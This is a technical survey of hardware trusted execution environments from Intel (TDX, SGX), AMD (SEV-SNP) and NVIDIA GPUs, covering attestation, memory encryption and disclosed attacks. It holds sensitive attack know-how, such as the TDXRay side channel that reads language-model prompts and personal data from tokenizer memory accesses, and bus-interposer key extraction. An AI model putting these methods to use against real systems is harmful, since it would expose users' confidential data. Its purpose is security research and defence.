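# Hardware-backed isolation in CPUs and GPUs: trusted execution environments from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA since 2024

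## What a trusted execution environment protects, and against whom

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area for running code that a computer's hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and can authenticate to a remote party. Intel and AMD build TEEs into their server processors, and since 2023 NVIDIA has offered them on its data-centre GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models. The main users are cloud customers, who can process medical records or the weights of an AI model on rented machines without giving the machines' owner a way to read them.

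Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but normally not data being computed on. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2022) calls these three states data at rest, data in transit and data in use. Encrypting the first two is routine because the data doesn't have to be processed while it is stored or sent. To compute on data, a processor normally needs the unencrypted values. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (Wilke, 2025) attributes their limited adoption to their heavy performance overhead.

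On an ordinary server, data sits unencrypted in main memory, where whoever runs the host can read it. The host is the physical server with its firmware, operating system and hypervisor, the software that creates and runs virtual machines. A virtual machine (VM) is a software imitation of a complete computer, and one server usually runs many VMs for unrelated customers. The hypervisor protects these customers from one another, but nothing protects them from the hypervisor, so an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password, can copy a VM's entire memory.

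A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) has memory and processor state that the host cannot read or alter. The processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that host software cannot obtain, restricts the host's access to it, and hides the VM's register contents whenever control returns to the hypervisor. The host still starts the VM, gives it processor time and carries its network traffic. The VM's code needs as much protection as its data, because a host that could replace the code could install a program that reveals the data.

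The customer still has to trust the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) divides it into the manufacturer's part (the chip and its signed firmware) and the user's part (the software inside the TEE). TEEs are designed to exclude the hypervisor from this base. A badly configured web server inside the VM is still part of it, and is as easy to break into as it would be without a TEE.

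### Checking a machine from a distance

Isolation is of little use to customers who cannot verify that it is switched on, because a dishonest operator could present an ordinary VM as confidential to get their data. Attestation lets customers check by providing a signed report, traceable to the chip maker, of which hardware and software are running. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) does not classify a deployment as confidential computing without attestation.

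The sequence on Intel and AMD systems, as Wilke describes it, runs roughly like this:

1. **Measurement.** The customer sends the host an image of the VM's initial software, unencrypted and with no secrets in it. The host loads the image through an interface that the chip's trusted hardware or firmware provides. That interface computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes) over the contents and their layout in memory. When the VM is ready to start, the interface closes.
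2. **Challenge.** The customer's verifier sends the running VM a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
3. **Report.** Software in the VM generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and requests a report. The trusted hardware or firmware puts the nonce and the public key into the report beside the measurement, the firmware versions and the security settings. It signs the whole with the attestation key, a secret key unique to that chip.
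4. **Check.** The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the signature back to the chip maker, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurement and versions with reference values, meaning those it expects from a known image on up-to-date firmware.
5. **Release.** If everything matches, the customer encrypts a secret with the VM's public key and sends it over. Often the secret is itself a key, which opens an encrypted disk.

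Without the nonce, the host could replay an old report. Without the public key in the report, the host could run a genuine VM, forward that VM's valid report, and receive the secret encrypted to its own key. Without the measurement, as ANSSI points out, a valid signature would only show that a TEE exists somewhere, not what code runs in it.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) defines the commonly used terms for attestation. The machine being examined is the attester, the party that checks its evidence is the verifier, and the party that acts on the result is the relying party. The verifier and relying party can be separate organisations. In one example, the owner of a machine-learning model releases the model, or the key to it, only after a successful check.

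A measurement mostly describes the VM at launch. The Confidential Computing Consortium warns that attestation will not detect an attacker who breaks into the VM later. The host can also add memory pages after startup, and the hardware does not measure those. A careful design therefore has every stage of the boot process verify the next one before running it. ANSSI found in 2025 that no current cloud offering of confidential VMs let customers audit this whole chain, often because the provider supplied the VM's first firmware and did not open it to review. Attestation also depends on the attestation keys staying secret, because anyone who extracts one can sign a valid-looking report for a machine with no protection.

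### Reading, altering and replaying memory

Data is unencrypted inside the processor, where access rules keep the host out. Main memory sits on separate modules, and data travels to it over wires that a person can touch, so the processor encrypts the data before sending it. How much protection this encryption gives depends on the design.

Suppose a confidential VM stores an account balance. Confidentiality means that the host sees only ciphertext when it reads that memory. Integrity means that if the host overwrites the ciphertext, the processor detects the change and does not use the decrypted result. Freshness means that memory returns the latest value written, not an older one. If the balance was 500 on Monday and 20 on Tuesday, a host that saved Monday's ciphertext and could write to memory might restore it on Wednesday. The restored ciphertext would look valid because the VM did write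 it, with the right key, at that address. An integrity code stored next to the data doesn't prevent this, because the host can save and restore the code too.

Current server TEEs encrypt main memory deterministically, so the ciphertext depends on the key, the address and the value, and on nothing else. For AMD's processors Wilke gives the formula

$$C = \mathrm{AES}_K(m \oplus T(p)) \oplus T(p)$$

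where $m$ is a 16-byte block of data, $p$ its physical address, $K$ the VM's key, $\oplus$ the bitwise "exclusive or", and $T(p)$ a mask that the processor derives from the address and from random numbers it draws at boot. AES is the standard block cipher. No term changes between one write and the next. In a toy version, with invented ciphertexts:

| Write | Address | Value | What an observer of memory sees |
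|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | yes | 7F3A |
| 2 | 1000 | no | C21E |
| 3 | 1000 | yes | 7F3A |
| 4 | 2000 | yes | 09B4 |

The observer can tell without any key that write 3 restored the value from write 1. If the observer learns from another source that write 1 was "yes", they know that write 3 was "yes" too. Write 4 stores the same value at another address, but it looks unrelated because the mask differs between addresses. Real memory holds far more varied data than this example, but researchers have recovered cryptographic keys from repetitions of this sort.

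Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), released in 2015, avoided this weakness by mixing a counter into the encryption and advancing it at every write, so the same value never gave the same ciphertext twice. The counters also had to be stored in main memory, where an attacker might restore old values, so SGX protected them with a tree of checksums and kept the top of the tree inside the processor. It had to check a path through the tree at every read and update one at every write.

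By Wilke's account, the tree and its codes took up roughly 25% extra memory, and Intel capped the protected area at 256 MB for all SGX programs on a machine combined. On a server with 1 TB of memory, 4,096 times as much, bookkeeping would take up some 256 GB at the same ratio, and a tree that branches eight ways would need four more levels. Customers wanted to protect databases and whole operating systems, and the chip makers chose capacity over freshness. The version of SGX that Intel released for large servers in 2021 covers up to 512 GB per processor socket but doesn't guarantee freshness, and neither do Intel's and AMD's confidential VMs.

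Vendors use access rules to compensate for the weakness of deterministic memory encryption. Intel's processors stop host software from reading or writing the encrypted memory, while the AMD design that Wilke studied stops only writes. Wilke judges deterministic encryption alone to be enough only against an attacker who gets a single snapshot, such as a thief who chills the memory modules, removes them and reads them in another computer. Rules that block reads stop host software from observing the memory repeatedly. They can't stop a probe on the wires between processor and memory, because they apply only inside the processor.

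### From enclaves to virtual machines, and the problem of the GPU

Besides having limited memory, SGX protects only an enclave, a sealed-off part of a single program that cannot contain an operating system. Developers therefore had to split each application into a trusted part and an untrusted part that dealt with the outside world. This kept the trusted computing base small enough to review. But frameworks soon appeared for running entire applications inside enclaves, and ANSSI observes that these removed that benefit.

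AMD took a different approach in 2016 with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which protects a complete virtual machine (VM). Intel announced Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which takes the same approach, in 2021. Customers can move an existing VM over with little or no rewriting, but the trusted computing base then includes a whole operating system whose developers did not expect hostile hardware. In *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, Reshetova and Bilbao describe how a misbehaving host can feed the Linux kernel malformed device data, a false time of day, and poor randomness for generating keys.

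Extending this protection to GPUs was harder. A VM doesn't have to trust a disk or a network card, because they only store or carry data, which the VM can encrypt first. But a GPU has to compute on unencrypted data. It is also a separate device with its own memory, and the VM's driver (the program that operates the GPU) reaches it over PCIe, the standard bus between a processor and its add-in cards. The host controls that bus. An ordinary GPU cannot hide its memory from the host, so an AI model in a confidential VM lost its protection when the driver sent it to the GPU.

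The hardware that blocks the host from accessing a confidential VM's memory also blocks the GPU, according to NVIDIA's developer documentation. The VM and GPU therefore exchange encrypted data through a bounce buffer, a region of unprotected memory. The driver encrypts a batch of data and copies it to the buffer, and the GPU fetches it and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. Results return the same way. The host can read the buffer, but it contains only ciphertext.

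*Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) explains that TDX gives shared memory neither confidentiality nor integrity, so the two ends must encrypt this traffic themselves. That requires a GPU that can hold a key and prove that it is genuine, and NVIDIA's H100 was the first commercial GPU to do so. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how, on the H100 and its successor the H200, both ends agree on a shared key and use a cipher that also detects tampering.

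### Attackers in scope and out of scope

ANSSI sorts the possible attackers into other tenants on the same server, administrators of the host, people with physical access, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. Ordinary virtual machines are already supposed to withstand other tenants. TEEs add resistance to the administrator. Their designers assume the administrator controls the firmware, operating system and hypervisor, and can interrupt the VM at any moment. Reshetova and Bilbao note that the operator need not be malicious. Host software is large and has bugs, so it is safer not to depend on it.

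Trusted execution environments do not protect against denial of service. The host allocates processor time and memory and can switch the server off, so no chip feature could guarantee that a VM keeps running. Bertani et al., in *Confidential Computing*, compared the documented threat models of confidential VMs from Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM and found that all of them exclude attacks on the guest's availability.

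Most side channels are also outside the scope of protection. A side channel leaks information through timing, access patterns or power use. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives the example of an elliptic-curve cryptography routine that processes a secret number bit by bit, performing a doubling for every 0 and a doubling plus an addition for every 1. Someone who measures the processor's power draw can work out the number without breaking the encryption. Performing a dummy addition after each 0 evens out the power draw. Programmers are partly responsible for fixes like this, which are manageable for a cryptographic library but impractical for all the software in a virtual machine. The host is well placed to exploit the remaining side channels because it manages memory and can track which 4 KB pages a VM accesses.

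The industry has not been consistent about which physical attacks TEEs should protect against. In 2022 the Confidential Computing Consortium put long, invasive attacks, such as scraping down a chip or probing it with an electron microscope, out of scope, but counted monitoring the memory bus as a basic attack that TEEs should address. It left each vendor to decide whether to address memory replay. In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that observes traffic to DDR5 memory through an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no mitigation because AMD considers physical attacks out of scope for its confidential VMs. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position.

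A few weeks before that disclosure, ANSSI concluded that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It based this on ten years of published breaks and the exclusion of physical attacks, and recommended the technology as an extra layer on machines whose operator the customer already trusts. Attestation does little to help customers find such an operator. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that the attestation report does not identify who is hosting the VM, so a customer cannot tell from it whether the server is in a guarded data centre or in a room where the owner can open the case.

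## Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)

Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) runs confidential VMs, which Intel calls trust domains. Cheng and colleagues describe it as combining mostly existing Intel technologies: virtualization hardware, a memory controller that can encrypt with many different keys, and SGX for attestation. The main new part is the TDX module, an Intel-signed program that sits between the hypervisor and every trust domain.

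### The TDX module and what it controls

An ordinary hypervisor allocates memory and processor time to its VMs and maintains the tables and saved registers that define each VM. Under TDX, the hypervisor still allocates resources, but the TDX module maintains the tables and registers.

The TDX module runs in a processor mode called Secure Arbitration Mode (SEAM), in a reserved range of memory that the hypervisor, the firmware and attached devices cannot access. The hypervisor enters SEAM with a special instruction that carries a request, such as giving a trust domain another page of memory. The module checks the request and either carries it out or returns an error.

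The host cannot replace the TDX module with its own program. A microcode routine called MCHECK first checks the server's configuration, and two small Intel loaders then verify the module before it can run (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, 2026). Intel publishes the module's source code with instructions for rebuilding the official binary, so outsiders can confirm that the signed module matches the published code. They cannot do this for MCHECK, which is closed source.

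Intel's *tdx-module* page lists the structures that keep trust domains apart, including a private set of page tables. A VM's memory addresses go through two translations. The VM's own tables produce an address that the VM takes to be physical, and a second set of tables converts it to a real location in the server's memory. A hypervisor that controlled the second set could point a VM's address at a page of its choosing without the VM noticing. For private memory, TDX uses the Secure Extended Page Tables as the second set, and only the module can edit them. One bit of the address selects between private memory and memory shared with the host, which holds bounce buffers. The processor does not run code from shared memory.

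Each trust domain also has its own encryption key, which exists only inside the processor. Software refers to the key by a number, the host key identifier, in the upper bits of the memory address. The processor reserves a block of these numbers for trust domains and, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, makes them accessible only in SEAM. The module also keeps a table that records whether each physical page is in use and its owner, so it can refuse to give one page to two trust domains.

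### One launch, with a hostile hypervisor

The hypervisor starts every trust domain, so it takes part in each step of the launch.

1. **Creation.** The hypervisor offers the module a physical page for the trust domain's root record and a key number. The module refuses if either is already in use.
2. **Key.** At the hypervisor's request, the module installs an encryption key for that number in the memory controller. The hypervisor never sees the key.
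3. **Settings.** The hypervisor supplies the settings, such as which processor features the trust domain will have and whether the host may debug it. Debugging gives the host full access to the trust domain's memory, and the hypervisor is free to turn it on. The setting appears in the attestation report.
4. **Contents.** The hypervisor passes in the initial software page by page. The module encrypts each page with the new key and, when asked, adds its contents to a running hash. If the hypervisor alters a page or skips the hashing of one, the final hash comes out differently.
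5. **Sealing.** The hypervisor asks the module to finalise the hash. The module then marks the trust domain as runnable, and the hash can no longer change.

A hostile hypervisor can therefore launch the wrong software or a debuggable trust domain. Both changes appear in the attestation report, so the hypervisor gains little if the customer checks the report before sending any secrets.

### One memory access, with a hostile hypervisor

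The hypervisor supplies a running trust domain's memory pages, so it knows the physical location of a page that holds a customer's password.

If the hypervisor reads a trust domain's private memory with its own key number, the memory controller returns zeros. Each 64-byte line of memory has an ownership bit that marks whether it belongs to a trust domain, and the controller checks this bit before returning data. Because the hypervisor cannot read even the ciphertext, it cannot watch for repeated values. It also cannot use the trust domain's key number, because the processor rejects reserved key numbers from host software.

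*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hypervisor can write to the page, but the trust domain's next read of the modified line causes an integrity violation. The hypervisor can therefore only crash the trust domain this way.

The hypervisor cannot edit a trust domain's private page tables, but it can have the TDX module remove a page and add a new one, since servers need to move memory around. The module clears the new page, and the trust domain must explicitly accept it before using it, so the hypervisor cannot slip in old or forged contents unnoticed. The hypervisor also cannot read the trust domain's registers by interrupting it, because the module saves them in encrypted memory and clears them before returning control.

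### Encryption and integrity options

TDX encrypts memory with AES in XTS mode. The formula has the same form as AMD's, so it is also deterministic. Intel's processors used 128-bit keys until Xeon 6, which uses 256-bit keys.

Intel offers two levels of integrity protection. Logical integrity uses only the ownership bit, which is enough to detect writes by host software. Cryptographic integrity adds a 28-bit message authentication code, a keyed checksum of the data that the processor verifies at each read. A random change to the ciphertext would have about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing this check. Intel recommends the cryptographic option as additional protection against physical attacks that make two addresses point to the same memory, and says it is available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors.

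Neither option provides freshness, and an early white paper by Intel already excluded the replay of memory through physical attacks.

### From launch hash to signed quote

The hash from the launch describes only the initial software, usually the VM's firmware. To cover what loads afterwards, each trust domain has four runtime measurement registers. Software inside the trust domain can add to a register but cannot set it to a value of its choice:

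$$R_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{SHA384}(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, d)$$

Here $d$ is the hash of the item being recorded, such as an operating-system kernel, and $\|$ means joining two values end to end. The firmware records the kernel before starting it, so a malicious kernel cannot erase the entry that identifies it. The registers contain only what the boot software records, so a boot stage that records nothing leaves a gap.

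To prove its state, a trust domain requests a report from the module. The report contains the launch hash, the four registers, the settings, the version numbers of the module and other trusted parts, and 64 bytes of the trust domain's own data, enough to hold a hash of the customer's nonce and a public key. The processor protects the report with a key that never leaves the chip, so the report can be checked only on the same server. The quoting enclave, an SGX enclave written by Intel, checks the report and signs it with the attestation key. The signed report, called a quote, goes to the customer's verifier.

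TDX inherits SGX's weaknesses through its quoting enclave, which keeps the attestation key in memory that has the same counterless encryption. An attacker who extracts the key can forge quotes without breaking TDX's own isolation. Intel has acknowledged that physical attacks on this encryption can reach SGX attestation keys, but it considers such attacks outside what AES-XTS was meant to prevent and did not plan to assign them a vulnerability number. TEE.fail demonstrated the extraction of such keys in 2025.

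Attestation can also lag behind updates to a running server. Swidowski and colleagues found that after an operator updates the processor's microcode, quotes don't reflect the change until the quoting enclave restarts, and the trust domain gets no signal to request a new quote. The customer has to rely on the cloud provider to apply security updates promptly.

Intel's index of specifications suggests that the company is working on some of these problems. In December 2025 Intel listed Platform Ownership Endorsements, which let a remote party establish who physically controls a server. The standard attestation report does not include this information. In February 2026 Intel released for review a draft extension that gives the TDX module a role in quoting. The extension could reduce the dependence on SGX, although specifications in this part of the index are subject to change.

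### Processor generations and module versions

A server's TDX features depend on both its processor and the version of the module it runs. Intel's compatibility list, reviewed in February 2026, and its other documents give the following picture for processors:

| Processor | AES key | TDX features Intel lists |
|---|---|---|
| 4th Gen Xeon | 128 bits | Basic trust domains, on a wide range of models |
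| 5th Gen Xeon | 128 bits | Live migration; module updates without shutting down trust domains; cryptographic integrity |
| Xeon 6 with E-cores (efficiency cores) | 256 bits | The same features, with the longer key |
| Xeon 6 with P-cores (performance cores) | 256 bits | The same, plus hardware for TDX Connect, Intel's version of trusted I/O |

Intel's *Hardware Selection* page also includes Xeon 6+ with E-cores among the supported families.

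Intel's module releases have added the following:

| Module version | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (source published in 2022) | Launch, isolation and attestation |
| 1.5 (beta source in November 2023) | Live migration; partitioning, which allows smaller VMs inside a trust domain |
| 1.5.06 | Stronger defence against single-stepping, in which the host pauses a VM after every instruction |
| 2.0 | TDX Connect |
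| 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14 | Fixes for five vulnerabilities that Google found |

Software support for TDX lags behind the hardware. Intel's setup guide covers launching, attesting and shutting down a trust domain on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and lists live migration, partitioning and TDX Connect as possible later additions.

### Security reviews of the module

Every trust domain on a server depends on the TDX module, so a bug in the module can undo all the protections above. Google (2023) reviewed version 1.0 with Intel. Microsoft and Intel reviewed version 1.5 before its release, and *Intel and Microsoft joint security review of Intel TDX 1.5*, an Intel post (IPAS_Security), reports that they found security weaknesses. Google then examined the later 1.5 code in the second and third quarters of 2025, and Swidowski and colleagues published the results in February 2026. This review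 was not fully independent, because Google sells confidential VMs that run on TDX and had Intel's help, but the team described a serious flaw in detail.

That flaw involved live migration, the transfer of a running trust domain to another server. The module on the receiving server imports the trust domain's settings, including the rule that the host may not debug it. Because the import is long, the module sometimes pauses to let the host do other work. Its programmers assumed that nothing would change the settings during a pause, so the module checked each setting as it arrived but not the whole set at the end. A request meant for creating new trust domains could therefore turn debugging on during the import.

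The host then had full access to the trust domain. The receiving server could be the same machine, so a malicious operator could begin a migration, never finish it, and keep reading the trust domain's memory while it ran. Intel rated the flaw's severity 7.9 out of 10. It affected only trust domains whose settings permitted migration, and customers can see those settings in the attestation report. Google had never enabled the migration feature in production.

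The four other vulnerabilities, with scores from 4.1 to 4.4, could leak the module's memory. In one, a malformed migration message made the module read up to 8 KB past the end of a buffer. The other three relied on speculative execution, in which a processor executes instructions before a safety check finishes and leaves traces in its cache even after it discards the results. These leaks are more serious than their scores indicate, because the module's address space also contains private memory of the trust domains it is serving.

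Intel distributed the fixes between September and December 2025 but withheld the details from the public until 10 February 2026 to give cloud providers time to test and install the fixes. It planned to wait until then to start the process that lets customers' verifiers distinguish patched servers from unpatched ones.

Swidowski and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the module's growth. Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code, and a flaw in a feature's code can endanger customers who never use the feature. They recommend switches that disable a feature for the whole server and show up in attestation. They also recommend rewriting the module in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which they think would have almost eliminated one class of bug they found. Their review did not cover side channels that reveal a trust domain's memory accesses, the companion software that handles migration,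 or MCHECK.

### TDXRay: reading prompts from memory accesses

A hypervisor that cannot read a trust domain's memory can still learn which parts of it the trust domain uses. Single-stepping, which interrupts the trust domain after each instruction, gives an attacker a very detailed view, so the TDX module detects it and lets the trust domain run a random number of instructions before the next interruption. Researchers defeated the first version of this defence in 2024 by slowing the processor down, and Intel responded with module version 1.5.06. In *TDXploit* (2025), Rauscher and colleagues predicted the new defence's random choices and single-stepped with more than 99.99% accuracy. Each step took about 3.7 milliseconds, slow enough for a program to notice. Intel announced plans for a fix.

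Hornetz and colleagues, a group from CISPA, Google and the University of California San Diego, took a route that doesn't need single-stepping. They found four side channels, each of which uses a legitimate function of the processor or the module:

| Name | Legitimate function | What the host learns |
|---|---|---|
| SEPTrace | Temporarily blocking a page, so that the host can move or merge memory | Which 4 KB page the trust domain touches, and in what order |
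| Load+Probe | Reading a private address, which returns zeros | Whether the trust domain recently read or wrote that 64-byte line, because the read takes longer if it did |
| TSX-Probe | Transactions, groups of memory operations that succeed or fail together | Whether the line is in the cache of the same processor core, without any timing |
| MWAIT-Probe | Putting a core to sleep until someone touches a chosen address | The moment when the trust domain uses a line |

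In each case the designers hid the contents of memory but left access patterns visible. The TDXRay tool combines page tracking with the cache measurements to record a trust domain's memory accesses without changing the software inside it.

The attack was tested on a language model. Before the model processes a prompt, a tokenizer splits the text into fragments and looks up a number for each one in a large table. Each fragment has its own place in the table, so the sequence of places visited reveals the text. An attacker needs to know the model's vocabulary, which is public for most open models, but not its weights. Because the tokenizer normally runs on the CPU, moving the model itself to a GPU in confidential mode would not prevent the attack.

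The test used llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running language models, in a trust domain on a Xeon 6 server. The host first had to find the table in memory, which took about six hours and involved sending thousands of its own prompts. This search worked almost perfectly, and its result stayed valid until the program restarted. After the search, the host needed to observe each user's prompt only once.

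| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between recovered and original text | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Prompts recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Full credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Average time to tokenize a prompt under observation | 62.1 ms | 346 ms |

The similarity scores come from 500 one-sentence questions, after another language model cleaned up the recovered text. The figures for personal data come from 500 invented user profiles, without that cleanup. A user would hardly notice the delay. The tests used a trust domain with only one virtual processor and a fixed server clock speed to reduce noise, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a busy commercial service.

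In November 2025, the researchers reported the attack to Intel and several companies that offer private AI services, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. In its response, *TDXRay* (2026), Intel described the attack as relying on "architecturally permitted observation" of shared resources and said that developers could prevent it by following Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD, in a response also titled *TDXRay* (2026), classed all the techniques as known, documented and outside the threat model of its confidential VMs, and advised programmers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

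The advice is practical for this table. Hornetz and colleagues replaced it with a data-oblivious map, a structure whose access pattern looks the same whatever the program searches for. Lookups became 52 to 369 times slower but still took only microseconds each, which is little compared with the time a model needs to answer a short prompt. They left an efficient version for long prompts to future work.

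But a typical VM contains a lot of other software that was not written with this threat in mind, and the customer would have to find and rewrite every part whose memory accesses reveal something sensitive. The researchers also propose changes for Intel to make, such as keeping cache lines with different key numbers separate, which requires new processor hardware, and letting customers turn off page blocking for VMs that don't need it.

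## AMD SEV-SNP

AMD's confidential VMs use Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP), which first appeared in the EPYC 7003 series of server processors. The original SEV encrypted a VM's memory, and a 2017 extension also encrypted its registers whenever control passed to the hypervisor. In the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) says these earlier versions assume a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, one that may have bugs but doesn't attack its own VMs. SEV-SNP assumes a malicious hypervisor, possibly working with the server's firmware, its devices and other VMs.

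Encryption alone doesn't stop a malicious hypervisor from overwriting a VM's memory, restoring an old copy or swapping pages around. Under SEV-SNP, a VM that reads a private page should get either the value it last wrote there or an error. AMD promises this only against software attacks, so an attacker who tampers with the memory bus may still be able to make the VM read old data.

### Memory keys and the Reverse Map Table

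Each confidential VM has its own AES key, which comes from a hardware random number generator and stays in registers that software cannot read. The number of keys limits how many confidential VMs can run at once. According to AMD, the first EPYC generation had 15 keys, and the 9004 series has 1,006. The VM sets a bit in its own page tables to mark which pages are encrypted. Pages without the bit are shared with the host and hold the bounce buffers.

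SEV-SNP uses the Reverse Map Table (RMP) to protect against tampering. The server has a single RMP, with one entry for every 4 KB page that VMs may use. Each entry records whether the page belongs to the hypervisor, a particular VM, or AMD's security processor. For a VM's page, the entry also records the address where the VM expects to find the page (the guest address) and a bit that shows whether the VM has accepted it.

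Unlike TDX, SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor keep editing the second set of page tables, which map guest addresses to physical addresses. After translating an address, the processor looks up the RMP entry for the physical address and blocks the access if the entry doesn't match. It caches the result with the translation to avoid repeating the lookup on every access. Software can change the RMP only through special instructions that enforce the rules.

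The processor checks every write, from any source, and every access by a confidential VM to its private pages. It does not check reads by the hypervisor, because AMD considered encryption enough protection against them.

### One remapping attempt

Suppose a bank's VM keeps account balances in a page at guest address A, stored at physical location X, and rewrites the whole page every night. The hypervisor can make the VM use Monday's balances on Wednesday without reading or writing any ciphertext. Just before Tuesday's rewrite, it points A to another location, Y, so the new balances go there. On Wednesday it points A back to X, which still holds Monday's balances. The original SEV does not prevent this.

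Under SEV-SNP, the VM validated its memory at startup, which set the validated bit in the entry for X. The attempt then goes as follows:

1. The hypervisor assigns Y to the VM at guest address A. This is a legitimate operation, since servers have to be able to give VMs more memory. The processor fills in the RMP entry for Y and clears its validated bit.
2. The hypervisor edits its page tables so that A leads to Y.
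3. The VM writes to A. The processor arrives at Y and reads the entry. The owner is right and the guest address is right, but the validated bit is 0, so the processor blocks the write and raises an exception inside the VM.
4. The VM's operating system knows that it has already validated A, so this exception should never occur. It can conclude that the hypervisor is attacking and shut down.

Other routes to the same goal run into other checks:

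| What the hypervisor tries | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| Writing old data directly to X | Owner: X belongs to the VM |
| Pointing A at a page that the hypervisor owns | Owner: the page doesn't belong to the VM |
| Pointing A at another of the VM's own pages | Guest address: the entry records a different one |
| Taking X back, restoring old ciphertext and assigning X to the VM again | Validated bit: reassignment clears it |

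The validated bit protects a VM only if its operating system keeps track of which guest addresses it has validated. An operating system that doesn't might respond to the exception by validating Y. X and Y would then both have valid entries for address A, and the hypervisor could switch between them at will. AMD therefore tells developers never to validate the same guest address twice. A VM can validate all its memory at startup and refuse to validate any afterward, or it can keep a list of the addresses it has validated.

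### The Platform Security Processor

The Platform Security Processor (PSP), which AMD also calls the AMD Secure Processor, creates VMs, measures their software and signs reports, which hardware checks alone cannot do. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) describes it as a small Arm Cortex-A5 processor on the same chip as the main cores, with internal memory for its own operating system and applications. It runs only firmware that AMD has signed. When a server powers on, the PSP starts first, sets up access to main memory and then wakes a main core to run the motherboard maker's firmware, which SEV-SNP treats as untrusted.

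The Platform Security Processor (PSP) is the root of trust, so the rest of SEV-SNP's security depends on its correctness. It manages the VMs' memory keys and sets up the Reverse Map Table (RMP). The setup is delicate because RMP entries also protect the memory that holds the RMP, and at first there are no entries. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) calls this a catch-22 and describes an attack on the setup.

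To launch a VM, the hypervisor sends commands to the PSP through a mailbox, a set of registers that both can access. The PSP loads the VM's initial pages and hashes their contents together with their guest addresses and types, so loading the right code at the wrong address changes the hash. The customer can supply a signed identity block containing the expected hash, which the PSP accepts only if the two hashes match. The customer can also set a policy for the VM. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) includes policies that require 256-bit memory encryption and others that concern the processor's power meter, whose readings can act as a side channel.

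When the hypervisor runs short of memory and moves a VM's page to disk, the PSP records the page's guest address and an authentication tag in a page that the hypervisor cannot write to. When the hypervisor loads the page back, the PSP checks that it is unchanged and returns it to the same guest address.

### Privilege levels inside a VM

SEV-SNP can divide a VM into four virtual machine privilege levels, from VMPL0, the most powerful, to VMPL3. Each virtual processor runs at one level, and each RMP entry records whether each level may read the corresponding page, write to it or run code from it. When a VM validates a page, VMPL0 gets full permission and the other levels get none. A level can then grant permissions to the levels below it, but never more than it has.

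Virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs) allow a small security program to run at VMPL0 while an ordinary operating system runs at VMPL3. The program could mark the operating system's code as read-only, and an intruder who took over the operating system could not undo that. On an ordinary server a hypervisor often does this job, but under SEV-SNP the hypervisor itself may be malicious.

Code at VMPL0 can also handle the VM's interactions with the hypervisor. Operating systems assume that interrupts arrive only at certain moments, and a malicious hypervisor might break that assumption. In an optional mode, the hypervisor can send only one kind of signal, and the code at VMPL0 decides when to pass interrupts on. This arrangement also lets customers run older operating systems that don't support SEV.

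The customer has to trust whatever code runs at VMPL0, because it can read all of the VM's private memory. If the cloud provider supplies that code without opening it to review, the customer has to trust the provider again. ANSSI found this problem with the startup firmware of current cloud services.

### Attestation and the versioned key

A running VM can request an attestation report from the PSP at any time. The PSP creates keys at launch that protect messages between it and the VM, so the hypervisor relays the messages but cannot read them or alter them undetected. As on Intel's systems, the report includes data that the VM supplies.

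The PSP normally signs the report with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which it derives from a secret fused into the chip and the version numbers of the trusted firmware. On the 7003 and 9004 series, the version numbers cover the processor's microcode, the SEV-SNP firmware, and the PSP's operating system and bootloader. The 9005 series adds a fifth component. AMD issues certificates that link each VCEK to the company's signing key, and that signing key to its root key for the processor generation.

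AMD mixes in the versions because the earlier designs relied on the firmware to report its own version, and flawed firmware might report a false one. A one-way hash function $H$, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, removes that option. In a simplified scheme with only one version number $v$, the keys would form a chain:

$$K_{v-1} = H(K_v)$$

Firmware at version 5 receives $K_5$. It can compute $K_4$ and $K_3$ by hashing, but it cannot work backwards to $K_6$. If attackers exploit a bug in version 5 and steal its key, they can forge reports for version 5 and earlier. Once AMD releases version 6, customers can protect themselves by accepting only reports that verify against the certificate for version 6. This wouldn't help if the attackers obtained the chip's fused secret, from which they could derive every version's key.

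A VM can ask the PSP for a key to encrypt its stored data. After a firmware update, the PSP can still derive that key, so the data remains recoverable.

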